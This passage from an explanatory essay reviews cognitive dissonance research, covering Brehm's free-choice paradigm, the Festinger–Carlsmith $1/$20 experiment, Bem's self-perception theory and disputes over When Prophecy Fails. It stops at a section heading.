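# Cognitive dissonance research on whether people come to prefer what they chose or cannot change

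## What the experiments try to measure

Cognitive dissonance, according to the American psychologist Leon Festinger, who published the theory as a book in 1957, is an unpleasant state that arises when two of a person's thoughts, or a thought and an action, conflict. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962), a summary for general readers, compares the state to hunger. Just as a hungry person looks for food, a person in dissonance looks for a way to resolve the conflict, and may change an opinion, a behavior or even the perception of a fact to do so. If Festinger was right, people should like a thing better after choosing it than they did before. Psychologists have tested that prediction, and several close to it, for seventy years.

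In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and then says they are sour. A car buyer hesitates for weeks between two models, buys one, and within days thinks it is clearly the better car. Both seem to have changed what they like to fit their situation. Festinger listed cars, colleges, spouses and political candidates among the choices he hoped to explain, but the experiments that made the field well known used less important items, such as toasters and desk lamps.

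Researchers disagree about what produces such adjustments and, for some of the evidence, about whether any adjustment occurred. Festinger proposed that the change in liking relieves discomfort by removing the conflict. Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, does not require discomfort. It holds that people notice what they did and infer that they must like it, as an observer would. Statistical critics of both explanations argue that the standard experiment can show a change where there was none. Other researchers think the change happens during the decision, as people improve their estimate of how much they like each option, a process called value refinement.

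### Choosing, complying and being stuck

The car buyer's satisfaction could have several sources. She chose the car over another one. Since then she has praised it to her brother-in-law, more warmly than she felt, because he had recommended the other model. And the contract gives her no way to return it. (She has also driven it, which is a perfectly good reason to like a car, and an experiment has to keep that out.)

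Choice-induced preference change is a change in how much someone likes an option, caused by having chosen or rejected it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a buyer who has chosen between two cars knows of good features in the rejected car and flaws in the chosen one, and this knowledge conflicts with her decision. She can reduce the conflict by thinking worse of the rejected car or better of the chosen one.

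The buyer's praise of the car to the brother-in-law falls under a different line of research, which studies what happens when people say or do something that conflicts with what they think. These studies don't involve a rejected option. Festinger expected the conflict to be stronger the further the statement was from the speaker's private belief, and weaker the more good reasons the speaker had for making it. A buyer whom the dealer had paid well for a glowing review could explain her praise by the money and go on disliking the car.

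Constraint-induced preference change is a change in how much someone likes an option because it is imposed, irreversible or out of reach. Festinger opened his article with a demonstration for parents. The parent shows a child of three or four two equally attractive toys, says which one the child can keep and that the other must go back to the store, and asks which is nicer. Festinger reported that most children name the toy they are keeping. The children do not choose a toy or say anything against their beliefs, so neither can explain their preference.

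The fox in Aesop's fable did not choose to go without the grapes, and Festinger's reasoning fits him badly. Festinger expected people to disparage something they had gone without only when their reason for going without it was weak, because a strong reason leaves little conflict to relieve. The fox could not reach the vine, which is about as strong a reason as possible. Separate experiments are therefore needed to test whether people come to like what they are stuck with or dislike what they cannot have, even if there is good evidence that they come to prefer what they chose.

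### Preference, attitude and rating

A preference is liking one option more than another. An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable evaluation of a single thing, such as an object, a task or a political position. The literature often does not distinguish between the two, but this matters little because someone who likes a toaster more than a lamp has an attitude toward each and a preference between them.

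A rating is the number a person gives when an experimenter asks how much he or she likes something. Nobody observes the liking itself. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, write out the assumption that most of the debate shares. Each person has a true liking *u* for an item, and the rating *r* on any one occasion equals that liking plus an error:

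*r* = *u* + error, where the errors average zero.

The error covers whatever makes the same person answer differently an hour later, such as a passing mood, haste, or a toss-up between two points on the scale. If a student's liking for a lamp stays at 5.6 but she has to answer in whole numbers, she will write 6 on most days and 5 on some.

Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, ran the first experiment on choice and reported it in 1956 in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. Students rated household items twice, and Brehm checked how consistent the ratings were by correlating the two sets for items that had played no part in the choice. The correlation was 0.95 when the students had read nothing about the item in between and 0.89 when they had read a short report on it; 1.00 would mean that the first rating predicts the second exactly. These correlations are high, but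 the items ranged from coveted to unwanted, and it is much easier to put such different items in the same order twice than to separate two that a student likes about equally. The experiment asks students to choose between items they like about equally.

Choices, like ratings, are imperfect signs of liking. Researchers usually assume that people choose the item they like better more than half the time, but not always. Still, a choice can reveal a preference that the ratings miss. A student may rate two articles 6 while liking one slightly better, and she will tend to choose that one. Her later ratings may then differ even though her preference has not changed, which is called the selection artifact.

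There is also some doubt about what the ratings measure. Brehm told his students that "desirability" meant the net usefulness of an article once they had considered its attractiveness, its quality and their own need for it. A student might therefore rate a toaster a point lower because she now thought it was badly made, or because she had decided she didn't much need one. The lower rating doesn't show whether her beliefs about the toaster changed or her wants did.

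### The free-choice paradigm

In the free-choice paradigm, also called rate-choose-rate, people rate a set of options, choose between two of them, and rate the set again.

Brehm presented his version to 225 women from psychology classes at the University of Minnesota as consumer research. He showed each student eight new articles worth about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, and she rated each on an eight-point scale that ran up to "extremely desirable". As payment she could take home one of two articles, which Brehm claimed to have drawn at random but had actually picked using her ratings. One was always an article she had rated fairly high. The other was nearly as desirable to her in some cases and two or three points lower in the rest, because the theory implies more dissonance when the rejected article is more attractive. He boxed her choice and put it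 with her belongings so that she would believe it was hers. After reading some material about the products, she rated all eight again, on separate sheets to make it harder to copy her earlier answers from memory.

Another group of students received an article without choosing it. After Brehm corrected for the drift he expected from chance, their ratings of it did not change, and he concluded that ownership alone could not explain the rise in ratings of the chosen articles.

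The usual measure of the effect is the spreading of alternatives, or spread: the rating gap between the chosen and the rejected option after the choice, minus the same gap before it. With C for the chosen option, R for the rejected one, and 1 and 2 for the first and second rating,

spread = (C₂ − R₂) − (C₁ − R₁).

Suppose a student chooses a toaster over a desk lamp and gives these ratings, which are invented:

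| | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster (chosen) | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Desk lamp (rejected) | 5 | 3 | −2 |

The gap was 6 − 5 = 1 before the choice and is 7 − 3 = 4 after it, so the spread is 4 − 1 = 3. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, instead subtract the change in the rejected option's rating from the change in the chosen option's, which also gives 1 − (−2) = 3. If she had simply been in a better mood the second time and rated both articles a point higher, the spread would be zero, as it should be.

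The score depends heavily on which article counts as chosen. If the same student had picked the lamp and given the same ratings, the gap would have gone from −1 to −4, for a spread of −3. People do sometimes pick the option they rated lower, as 48 of Brehm's students did. He left them out of the main analysis and reported that the omission could not explain his results. The participant's choice determines which options the researcher compares as chosen and rejected, whereas in most experiments the researcher assigns the groups, usually at random.

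### Induced compliance

Induced compliance means getting people to act against their attitude with little outside pressure and then measuring the attitude. Researchers used to call it forced compliance, even though participants are supposed to feel that they could refuse. Later studies often measure this perceived choice by asking participants how free they felt to refuse the task.

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) is the model for this work. Each of 71 male students at Stanford spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools, then another half hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn, over and over. The experimenter then told him, falsely, that other students heard beforehand from a hired helper how enjoyable the tasks were. Pretending to be embarrassed, he said that the helper could not come that day and asked the student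 to tell the next person, who was already waiting, that the tasks had been fun. He offered some students $1 and others $20. The woman waiting was secretly working with the experimenters. She objected that a friend had found the experiment boring, which led most students to insist that it was very interesting.

Afterwards an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The interviewer did not know what anyone had earned and appeared to be working on a separate survey for the psychology department. The average rating was −0.45 in a control group that nobody had asked to say anything, −0.05 among students paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

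Festinger and Carlsmith, unlike Brehm, took no rating before the manipulation. They inferred the change by comparing the paid groups with a control group. In principle, this keeps participants from sorting themselves into groups by their own choices, but the experimenters discarded 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some were suspicious, and some refused the money or told the woman the truth. Twenty students remained in each group.

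### Reading the size of an effect

The two paid groups differ by 1.40 points, but how large that difference is depends on how much students' ratings vary. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The standard deviation here, calculated from the article's significance test, is about 2 points, so d is about 0.70. Because d is expressed in standard deviations, it can be used to compare a study that used an eight-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale.

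A confidence interval shows how precise a study's estimate is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals computed from it would contain the true value. For the difference between the $1 and $20 groups, the interval runs from a d of roughly 0.06, which is almost no difference, to roughly 1.3, which is a very large one. An interval that includes zero leaves open the possibility of no difference. This one just excludes zero, and with 20 people in each group it could hardly be much narrower.

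### Why philosophers care

Many theories of welfare and justice count people as better off when they get what they want, which is awkward if wants adjust to circumstances. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the term adaptive preferences for wants that shrink to fit what is available, and he drew on dissonance theory to describe how they form. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he held that people adapt without being aware of it, in reaction to the painful dissonance of wanting what they cannot have. The title chapter of Elster's book, *Sour grapes*, presents this as a problem for utilitarians. A fox kept from the grapes loses nothing by his own preferences, but he has those preferences only because he was sure he would not get the grapes. A preference formed this way is doubtful evidence of what is good for the one who has it. The fable illustrates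 this only roughly, as Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition, because the fox adopts a false belief about the grapes when he could simply have stopped wanting them. Elster objected to adaptation that happens without a person's awareness, but he allowed that people may deliberately train themselves to want what they can get, which he called character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with this verdict but finds that Elster never clearly distinguished the two. He proposes covert influence as the test, so that a preference is suspect when the person is necessarily unaware of its explanation.

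## The case that people change their preferences to relieve inconsistency

### Festinger's theory

Festinger built his theory from cognitions, which are anything a person knows, believes or feels about the world, themselves or what they are doing. "The lamp flickers", "I need a radio" and "I took the toaster" are all cognitions. Two cognitions may be unrelated. Festinger's example was the time a letter takes to go from New York to Paris by boat and the effect of a hot July on Iowa corn. Related cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other, and dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one follows from the other. Someone who is afraid despite knowing that only friends are nearby has two dissonant cognitions.

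Festinger used "follows" loosely. A person can fear his friends without contradicting himself, though most people would not expect it, and Festinger allowed that two cognitions could be dissonant in one culture and not in another. He admitted that this makes dissonance hard to measure, because nobody can list all of a person's cognitions or always say beforehand how two of them are related. But he thought many cases were clear enough to test, such as saying that a task was fun after finding it dull.

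The amount of dissonance depends on how important the cognitions are and on what share of them conflict. Festinger and Carlsmith wrote this as a fraction. Take one cognition, such as a student's knowledge that he told a stranger a dull task was fun. Let D be the total weight of everything he knows that is dissonant with it, and C the total weight of everything consonant with it. The dissonance then depends on

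D / (D + C).

Suppose the dullness of the task is the only dissonant element and has a weight of 6. (The weights are invented, since nobody can measure them.) The consonant elements are the student's pay and his wish to help the experimenter. If he gets $1, these might add up to 2, and the fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. If he gets $20, they might add up to 10, and the fraction is 6/16, or about 0.38. The larger payment has halved the dissonance, though the task is just as dull. Festinger also gave an extreme case, in which a stranger offers you a million dollars to announce that you like comic books. You would probably make the announcement, take the money and go on disliking comic books without discomfort.

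A person can reduce dissonance by changing what he does, as a smoker does when he quits. He can sometimes change his surroundings, although few people have that much control over them. Or he can add cognitions that support what he is doing, like the smoker who reads all the criticism he can find of the research on smoking. After a choice, he can also take the decision back, at least in his own mind. He can decide that the options offer much the same thing, like a boy who has to pick between a ball game and the circus and reflects that either one is a day out. Most directly, he can change his opinion of the options, which Festinger thought was probably the usual response.

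He explained this by resistance to change. When two cognitions conflict, the one that is easier to change should give way. Cognitions about plain facts are hard to change, because someone looking at green grass can hardly believe it is another color. A cognition about one's own behavior is as hard to change as the behavior itself, and nobody can undo a past action. A cognition is also hard to change if it fits with many others, since changing it would create new conflicts. A student's liking for a desk lamp is easy to change, because no outside fact settles how much she likes it and little else in her life depends on it. Once she has taken the toaster home instead, she will find it easier to think less of the lamp than to believe she never made the choice.

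Festinger also wrote that a person is in conflict before a decision, pulled toward both options, and that dissonance begins only when the person has committed to one of them. If preferences shift while people are still deciding, something other than dissonance must explain that part of the shift.

Dissonance theory is compatible with many outcomes. Festinger suggested that a car buyer with a strong fear of dissonance might announce right after the purchase that he had made a mistake. If both loving the car and regretting it can be responses to dissonance, neither is much of a test of the theory. Festinger's students and colleagues therefore needed situations in which the theory implied more change under one condition than under another, preferably where common sense implied the opposite.

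### Brehm's ratings

Brehm predicted that students' ratings of the household article they chose and the one they rejected would move apart after the choice, and would move further apart if they had been close to begin with. He also predicted that reading new information about the two articles would help widen the gap, by giving students good points of the one they had chosen.

Students initially rated the second article about one point below the first on the eight-point scale in the close pairs, and about two and a half points below in the distant pairs. After choosing, every student read four short reports, supposedly from a research organization, each listing two or three good points and two or three bad ones. For about half the students, the reports covered the two articles they had chosen between, and for the rest, other articles. The table gives the average changes in rating after Brehm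 subtracted the change he expected from chance and from the reports.

| Group | Students | Chosen article | Rejected article | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, reports on other articles | 27 | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Distant pair, reports on other articles | 33 | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close pair, reports on the pair | 27 | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Distant pair, reports on the pair | 30 | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
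| Gift, report on the gift | 30 | 0.00 | – | – |

The data supported the first prediction in three of the four groups that made a choice. Support for the second was weaker, though Brehm wrote that the data clearly supported it. Ratings of the close pairs spread apart more in both comparisons, but only the difference between 0.79 and 0.11 was statistically significant, and the difference between 0.92 and 0.62 could easily be chance. The third prediction failed, because ratings by students who read about their own pair spread slightly less than the others, if anything.

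The gift group's change is zero only after the correction. In the raw ratings, students who received an article as a gift lowered their rating of it by 0.40. Brehm used articles that had played no part in a choice to calculate that an article first rated about 6 would fall by about that much after a student read a report on it, probably because the reports mentioned faults. Subtracting this expected fall leaves zero. His conclusion about ownership does not depend on the correction. Students who chose from a close pair and then read about their article lowered its rating by only 0.04, which is 0.36 less than the gift group, although both groups had first rated their article about 6 and read the same kind of report. Chen and Risen object, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, that a choice also reveals preferences the chooser already had. The gift group can't settle this objection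 because nobody in it chose anything.

Brehm considered another explanation, that people dislike hard decisions and push the options apart to make deciding easier. He could test this because he had accidentally offered 30 students a choice between similar articles, such as a toaster and a sandwich grill, and had left them out of the main results. A choice between similar articles can be very hard, but the person gives up little, since the chosen article has most of the good points of the rejected one. If people change their ratings to make deciding easier, such choices should produce more change, whereas dissonance theory predicts less. Among students with a close pair, 88% of those choosing between similar articles reported some conflict over the decision, compared with 63% of those choosing between dissimilar ones. But only 27% of the first group changed their ratings in the direction dissonance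 theory implies, compared with 59% of the second. This is what Festinger would have expected, but only 11 students had a close pair of similar articles, and neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level.

### The dollar and the twenty dollars

Festinger and Carlsmith predicted something less obvious than what Brehm found, which is a large part of why their experiment became famous. Festinger reasoned that people paid little to lie would change their attitudes more than people paid well. If rewards make people like whatever earned the reward, the opposite might be expected. The students who got $1 did rate the tasks higher than those who got $20. By their tests, a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The $20 group did not differ reliably from the group that told no lie.

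The interviewer asked three other questions, which help show how specific the change was. One was how much the students had learned from the experiment about their own ability. Festinger and Carlsmith expected no difference between the groups, because the students had told the waiting woman nothing about this, and they found almost none. Another was whether the students would like to take part in a similar experiment. The averages followed the pattern of the main result (+1.20 for $1, −0.25 for $20 and −0.62 without a lie), but the answers varied too much for the differences to be significant. The $1 students also rated the scientific value of the study somewhat higher than the $20 students did, though this difference was not quite significant either. A higher rating would make sense as another way to reduce dissonance, since a lie told for important research is easier to excuse.

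Earlier experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King suggested a rival explanation. Janis and King had found that people moved toward a position after improvising a speech for it, and thought the speakers had persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. On that account, the $1 students might have changed their minds because they worked harder at the lie. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know how much each student had earned scored them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, so the $1 students had not put more into the lie.

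Festinger and Carlsmith's exclusion of some students is a harder problem. They had criticized an earlier experiment by Herbert Kelman because some of his participants never made the statement he was paying for, and the share who did rose with the reward. Their own experiment has a milder form of the same problem. Leaving aside the students who were merely suspicious, four of the 27 offered $1 refused the job, told the woman the truth or planned to, compared with two of the 24 offered $20. People who found the tasks unbearable may have been the least willing to praise them for a dollar. If all six would have rated the tasks −3, including them would lower the $1 average to about 0.6 and the $20 average to about −0.3, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 1.40 to 0.94. The $1 group would still have the higher average, but the difference would probably no longer be statistically significant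 with groups of this size.

### Freedom to refuse

Other psychologists soon found the opposite pattern. Milton Rosenberg suspected that when an experimenter offers students an unusually large sum, they feel he is testing their honesty and avoid showing that their views have changed. He had one person pay students to write an essay against their own views and a different person, apparently unconnected, measure their attitudes. Students who received more money changed their attitudes more. James Carlsmith, Barry Collins and Robert Helmreich then found both patterns in one 1966 study. Small payments changed attitudes more when people lied to someone face to face, and large payments changed them more when people wrote an anonymous essay.

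Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, proposed that the conflicting studies differed in how free participants had felt to say no. In their first experiment, smaller payments produced more attitude change when students felt free to refuse the essay, and larger payments produced more when the experimenters reduced that freedom. Their second experiment returned to Rosenberg's procedure, in which they thought students had in effect committed themselves before learning what the essay would pay. When they followed the procedure closely, larger payments again produced more change. Smaller payments produced more change when they altered it so that students could realistically back out after hearing the offer.

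This fits Festinger's fraction, because an order, like money, is a consonant reason for acting. A student who writes an essay because a professor told him to has ample justification, whatever he is paid. It also matters when he learns about the money. If he hears about it after he has committed himself, it can't have been his reason for agreeing, so it does little to justify the agreement and may simply improve his mood.

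Researchers then began varying people's freedom to refuse instead of their payment. In the usual version, the experimenter asks students to write an argument for something they oppose, such as higher tuition. Students in the high-choice group hear that taking part is voluntary, while those in the low-choice group just get instructions. The only difference between the groups is a sentence or two from the experimenter. If the high-choice group ends up more favorable to higher tuition, the writing can't be the reason, since both groups wrote. Most of the later evidence for dissonance theory relies on this comparison, but Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, found no significant difference between the high-choice and low-choice groups across 39 laboratories.

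### A pill said to cause tension

None of these experiments shows that anyone felt uncomfortable. Festinger compared dissonance to hunger, but Brehm measured ratings of toasters, which a student can change without feeling anything. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper looked for the discomfort with a method that other psychologists had used to study emotion. People often have to guess why they feel tense, and if someone gives them a wrong but believable explanation, they may stop looking for the right one.

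Zanna and Cooper gave students a pill with no active ingredient, supposedly for a study of memory. They told some students that the pill would make them feel tense, others that it would relax them, and others that it had no side effects. While the students waited for the pill to take effect, they wrote an essay supporting a ban on inflammatory speakers on campus, a ban they opposed. Some were clearly given a choice about writing it, and others were instructed to write it. Among students who expected no side effects, those with a choice became more favorable to the ban, as in earlier studies. Among students who expected tension, the effect of choice disappeared. Among those who expected to relax, it was larger than usual.

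Dissonance theory explains all three results. Students who felt uneasy about the essay and blamed the pill had no reason to reconsider the ban. Students who felt uneasy after taking something that should have relaxed them would conclude that the essay had bothered them a great deal. The effect of the pill's label is much harder to explain if people change their attitudes without any discomfort. The experiment is therefore probably the best single piece of evidence for Festinger's comparison of dissonance to hunger, although it is indirect, because Zanna and Cooper inferred the tension from its effect on attitudes.

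Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine took a more direct approach in 1994 by asking people how they felt. Participants who freely chose to argue against their own position reported discomfort, and they reported less of it once they had changed their attitude. Vaidis and colleagues list both studies among those that rely on small groups and note that Elliot and Devine's effects exceeded a d of 1.5. Effects that large are rare in social psychology, and when a small study finds one, it is more often a chance overestimate than a real effect of that size.

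### Responsibility or readiness for action

By the 1980s, many experiments had shown that people who contradicted themselves changed their attitudes in some situations but not in others. Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio concluded in 1984 that inconsistency was not the cause. They argued that the process starts when someone's behavior has an unwanted result that can't be reversed. The person has to feel responsible for the result, which requires having acted freely and having been able to foresee it. Feeling responsible produces arousal. If the person finds the arousal unpleasant and attributes it to what he did, he changes his attitude so that the result seems less bad. On this account, the $1 students came to like the tasks because they had misled a woman who was about to spend an hour doing them. Without that consequence, the mismatch between their words and their opinions would not have changed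 their attitudes.

An earlier experiment with 108 women supports this reading. Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, had participants tell a waiting person that a dull task was interesting, and varied the payment, the freedom to refuse and whether the lie had bad consequences. When the lie had no bad consequences, the size of the payment did not affect how much the women liked the task. When it did have bad consequences, women who were free to refuse liked the task more if they were paid less, while women who had to comply liked it more if they were paid more.

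Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues responded in 1996 with experiments meant to remove any unwanted consequences. In one, participants tasted an unpleasant drink, wrote a sentence saying they liked it and threw the paper away so that no one would read it. Those who had a choice about what to write still rated the drink more favorably than those who had none. Defenders of Cooper and Fazio can reply that telling a lie is itself an unwanted consequence, even if no one reads it. But if that counts, almost any inconsistent act has a bad consequence, and their version becomes hard to distinguish from Festinger's.

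Harmon-Jones went on to suggest why inconsistency bothers people. In his action-based model, beliefs and attitudes guide behavior, so conflicting ones make it hard to act. The discomfort pushes people to resolve the conflict. Someone who has chosen a job and keeps thinking about the other offer will do the job badly, so it helps to value the chosen job more and the rejected one less. The model implies that people should change their preferences most when they are about to act on a decision. In 2002 Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones reported more spreading among people who, after a hard choice, spent time planning how to carry out a project.

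The three versions make the same prediction about Brehm's students but different predictions about people who never chose. Festinger was willing to apply his theory to a child who likes the toy her parents let her keep. Cooper and Fazio's version does not seem to cover her, because she isn't responsible for losing the other toy. A tenant isn't responsible for a rent increase either, nor is a fox responsible for the height of a vine. Under the action-based model, whether a person's preference changes would depend on what the person has to do next. An employee whose company transfers him to another city has to live there, and he will manage better if he likes it. Disliking the grapes is useful to the fox only if it gets him to stop jumping and look for other food.

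### When Prophecy Fails

The most famous evidence for dissonance came from outside the laboratory. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin said she received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. The book explains this change as an attempt to reduce dissonance. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had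 lost his job over the prophecy and could not undo that, but each new convert would have given him another reason to think he had been right.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of them newly opened, and with UFO magazines of the period. He concludes that its main claims are false and that the authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. The book reports that apparently none of them printed his announcement, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did in September. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". After the flood failed to come, the group broke up. Martin told another magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that later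 followers compiled do not defend the prophecy.

The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he belittled Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead responded with a speech about keeping faith, which the researchers later used as evidence of dissonance. Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. According to Kelly, Martin wrote the message about the canceled flood only after this. Another observer invented a prophetic dream and pretended to receive messages from space.

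Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly focused too narrowly on recruiting. He argued that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to extraterrestrials after the prophecy failed, and that flaws in one study do less damage to the idea of dissonance than Kelly thinks. Kelly had anticipated the first point. Thousands of people who had never heard of Martin also believed in flying saucers, and the book was about whether her followers would keep believing in her prophecy. His evidence is weaker for the Laugheads than for Martin, since he found no record that they ever took the prophecy back, only that they stopped promoting it. On the forum LessWrong, a reply in the discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* makes a more mischievous objection. If Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues saw their own prediction fail and responded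 with a vigorous campaign to spread their theory. The theory predicts that people will behave this way, but ambition would explain the campaign equally well.

Kelly has a stronger case on the wider claim about religious groups. He cites later studies of failed prophecies, including one of an apocalyptic Pentecostal group in 1962, in which the failure did not lead to more recruiting. But this evidence concerns beliefs rather than preferences. Martin's followers had to decide whether a flood was coming, and nobody measured whether they liked anything more or less because they had committed themselves to it. Kelly's archival work affects the evidence from Brehm's ratings and the $1 experiment only indirectly. Festinger supervised the first study and co-wrote the second, and readers now have less reason to take his reports on trust.

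## The case that people infer their preferences from what they did

### Bem's argument

In *Self-Perception* (1967), Daryl Bem explained the $1 experiment without assuming that the participants felt any discomfort. He began with how children learn to talk about feelings. A parent can't point at a stomach ache as they would at a dog, so they see the child clutching his belly, guess what is wrong and supply the word. People therefore learn to describe their inner states partly from outward signs, and Bem thought they go on using those signs as adults. A man asked whether he likes brown bread might say he guesses he does, because he is always eating it, and his wife could infer that he likes it from the same evidence.

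Bem later stated the theory as two postulates. The first is that people come to know their attitudes partly by inferring them from their own behavior and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that, to the extent that their inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", they are in the same position as an outside observer. The second postulate limits the first, because people with clear inner cues, such as the taste of a rotten apple, don't need to infer their attitudes from their behavior.

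An observer also considers why a person acted. If an actor praises a film he is paid to promote, his praise is weak evidence of what he thinks of it. Similarly, a student who gets $20 to call a task interesting can attribute his words to the money. A student who gets $1 can't easily do that, so he concludes that the task must have been fairly interesting. On this account, he may never have felt any conflict, because he had no firm opinion of the task until the interviewer asked for one.

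Bem had already tested part of this idea. He trained people to answer questions truthfully when a light of one color was on and to lie when a light of another color was on. He then had them say that certain cartoons were funny or unfunny while one of the lights was on. Their later opinions of the cartoons moved more toward what they had said under the "truth" light than toward what they had said under the "lie" light. They had more reason to believe themselves under the "truth" light, but no more reason to feel uneasy and, if anything, less.

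### Asking outsiders to guess

If participants judge themselves as an observer would, then observers who know the circumstances should give the same answers as the participants. Bem had 75 students listen to a recording about a man who had taken part in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. One group heard only about the tasks. The other two groups also heard that he had accepted money to praise the tasks to the next person, and had done so. One of these groups heard that he was paid $1, and the other $20. All three groups estimated how enjoyable he had found the tasks, using the original experiment's scale from −5 to +5.

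| | Participants' own ratings | Observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |

The observers gave lower ratings than the participants throughout, but they too thought the man paid $1 had enjoyed himself most. Since the observers had nothing to feel uneasy about, Bem concluded that the participants' ratings could be explained without discomfort.

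In 1968, Russell Jones and several colleagues, including Brehm, objected that Bem's observers did not know what the man had thought of the tasks before he praised them. An observer might reasonably guess that someone willing to praise the tasks for a dollar was probably one of the few who had liked them, but a student who had just spent an hour turning pegs would know whether he was bored. When Jones's group told observers the person's starting attitude, the observers' guesses no longer matched what real participants did.

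Bem and Keith McConnell replied in 1970 that participants don't know their starting attitudes either. They measured students' opinions on whether students should control the curriculum, and a week later got them to write essays against their own view. When asked to recall their earlier opinion, students who had chosen freely to write the essay gave answers close to their new one. So observers who are told the starting attitude know more than the participant does. This answers the objection only in part, because people who had changed their minds to escape discomfort might also misremember their old opinion, since remembering it would bring the discomfort back.

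Even a perfect match between observers' and participants' ratings would show only that participants could have reached their ratings by inference, not that they did. Observers' inferences also depend on what they attend to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who attended to the person explained the act by the person's own motivation, whereas those who attended to the situation explained it by outside incentives.

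### Where the theories differ

In the early 1970s, two pairs of researchers thought they had found a decisive test between dissonance and self-perception. If dissonance drives attitude change, a vivid memory of one's old opinion should sharpen the conflict and produce more change. If people infer their attitudes from their behavior only when inner cues are weak, it should produce less. Snyder and Ebbesen asked some students to think over their views on student control of the curriculum before choosing to write against it, and the results fitted self-perception better. Ross and Shulman reminded some students of their earlier views after they had written, and the results fitted dissonance.

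Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, argued that neither pair had a real test, because each prediction can be reversed. A dissonance theorist can say that an opinion should change less when it is fresh in mind, while a self-perception theorist can say that acting against a well-known opinion is especially revealing. Greenwald's example was a priest, long known as an opponent of abortion legislation, who pickets with a sign in favor of abortion. An onlooker would probably think he held stronger views than the picketer next to him. When a result contradicts their theory, supporters of either one can blame the procedure. Bem and McConnell had themselves described the choice between the two theories as "a matter of loyalty or aesthetics".

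Greenwald limited his argument to what people say they think, and left open whether bodily reactions could test dissonance theory. The two accounts differ most clearly on arousal. In Zanna and Cooper's experiment, telling students that a pill would make them tense removed the effect of freely choosing to write an essay. Bem's theory doesn't explain this result. An observer who knew about the pill might attribute a student's tension to it, but not her decision to write the essay, so he would have no reason to revise his guess about her opinion.

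The theories also differ on how far an act must be from a person's prior attitude to change it. A person who says something close to what he already thinks should feel little dissonance, but he could still infer his attitude from having said it. Someone mildly in favor of a bike lane who signs a petition for three may conclude that he cares about cycling more than he thought.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed in *Dissonance and self-perception* that self-perception explains attitude change after people endorse a position in their latitude of acceptance, the range they find acceptable, and that dissonance explains it after they endorse one in their latitude of rejection, the range they find objectionable. To test this, they gave some participants an outside cause to blame for any tension. Among these participants, those who freely endorsed an objectionable position changed their attitudes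 no more than people with little choice, but those who freely endorsed an acceptable position still changed theirs.

Neither theory alone easily explains both results. If tension caused all the change, blaming the tension on something else should have stopped the change in both groups, and if tension caused none of it, doing so should have made no difference to either group. David Ronis and Greenwald disputed this reading, and Fazio and colleagues defended it in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979), arguing that only the combined account covers the whole literature. That account is probably still the best available, though it is hard to apply to Brehm's students. A student who takes home a toaster she likes has done nothing she objects to, which suggests self-perception. But she has also given up a lamp she likes, which Festinger considered the source of the dissonance. The 1977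 experiment concerned positions people endorsed, so it doesn't show which description is right.

The division also leaves both theories open to the same contrary evidence. An order explains why someone wrote an essay as well as a $20 payment does, so Bem, like Festinger, would expect attitudes to change more in people who feel free to refuse than in those who don't. Vaidis and colleagues did not find that difference in their large replication.

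### Cushman's useful fiction

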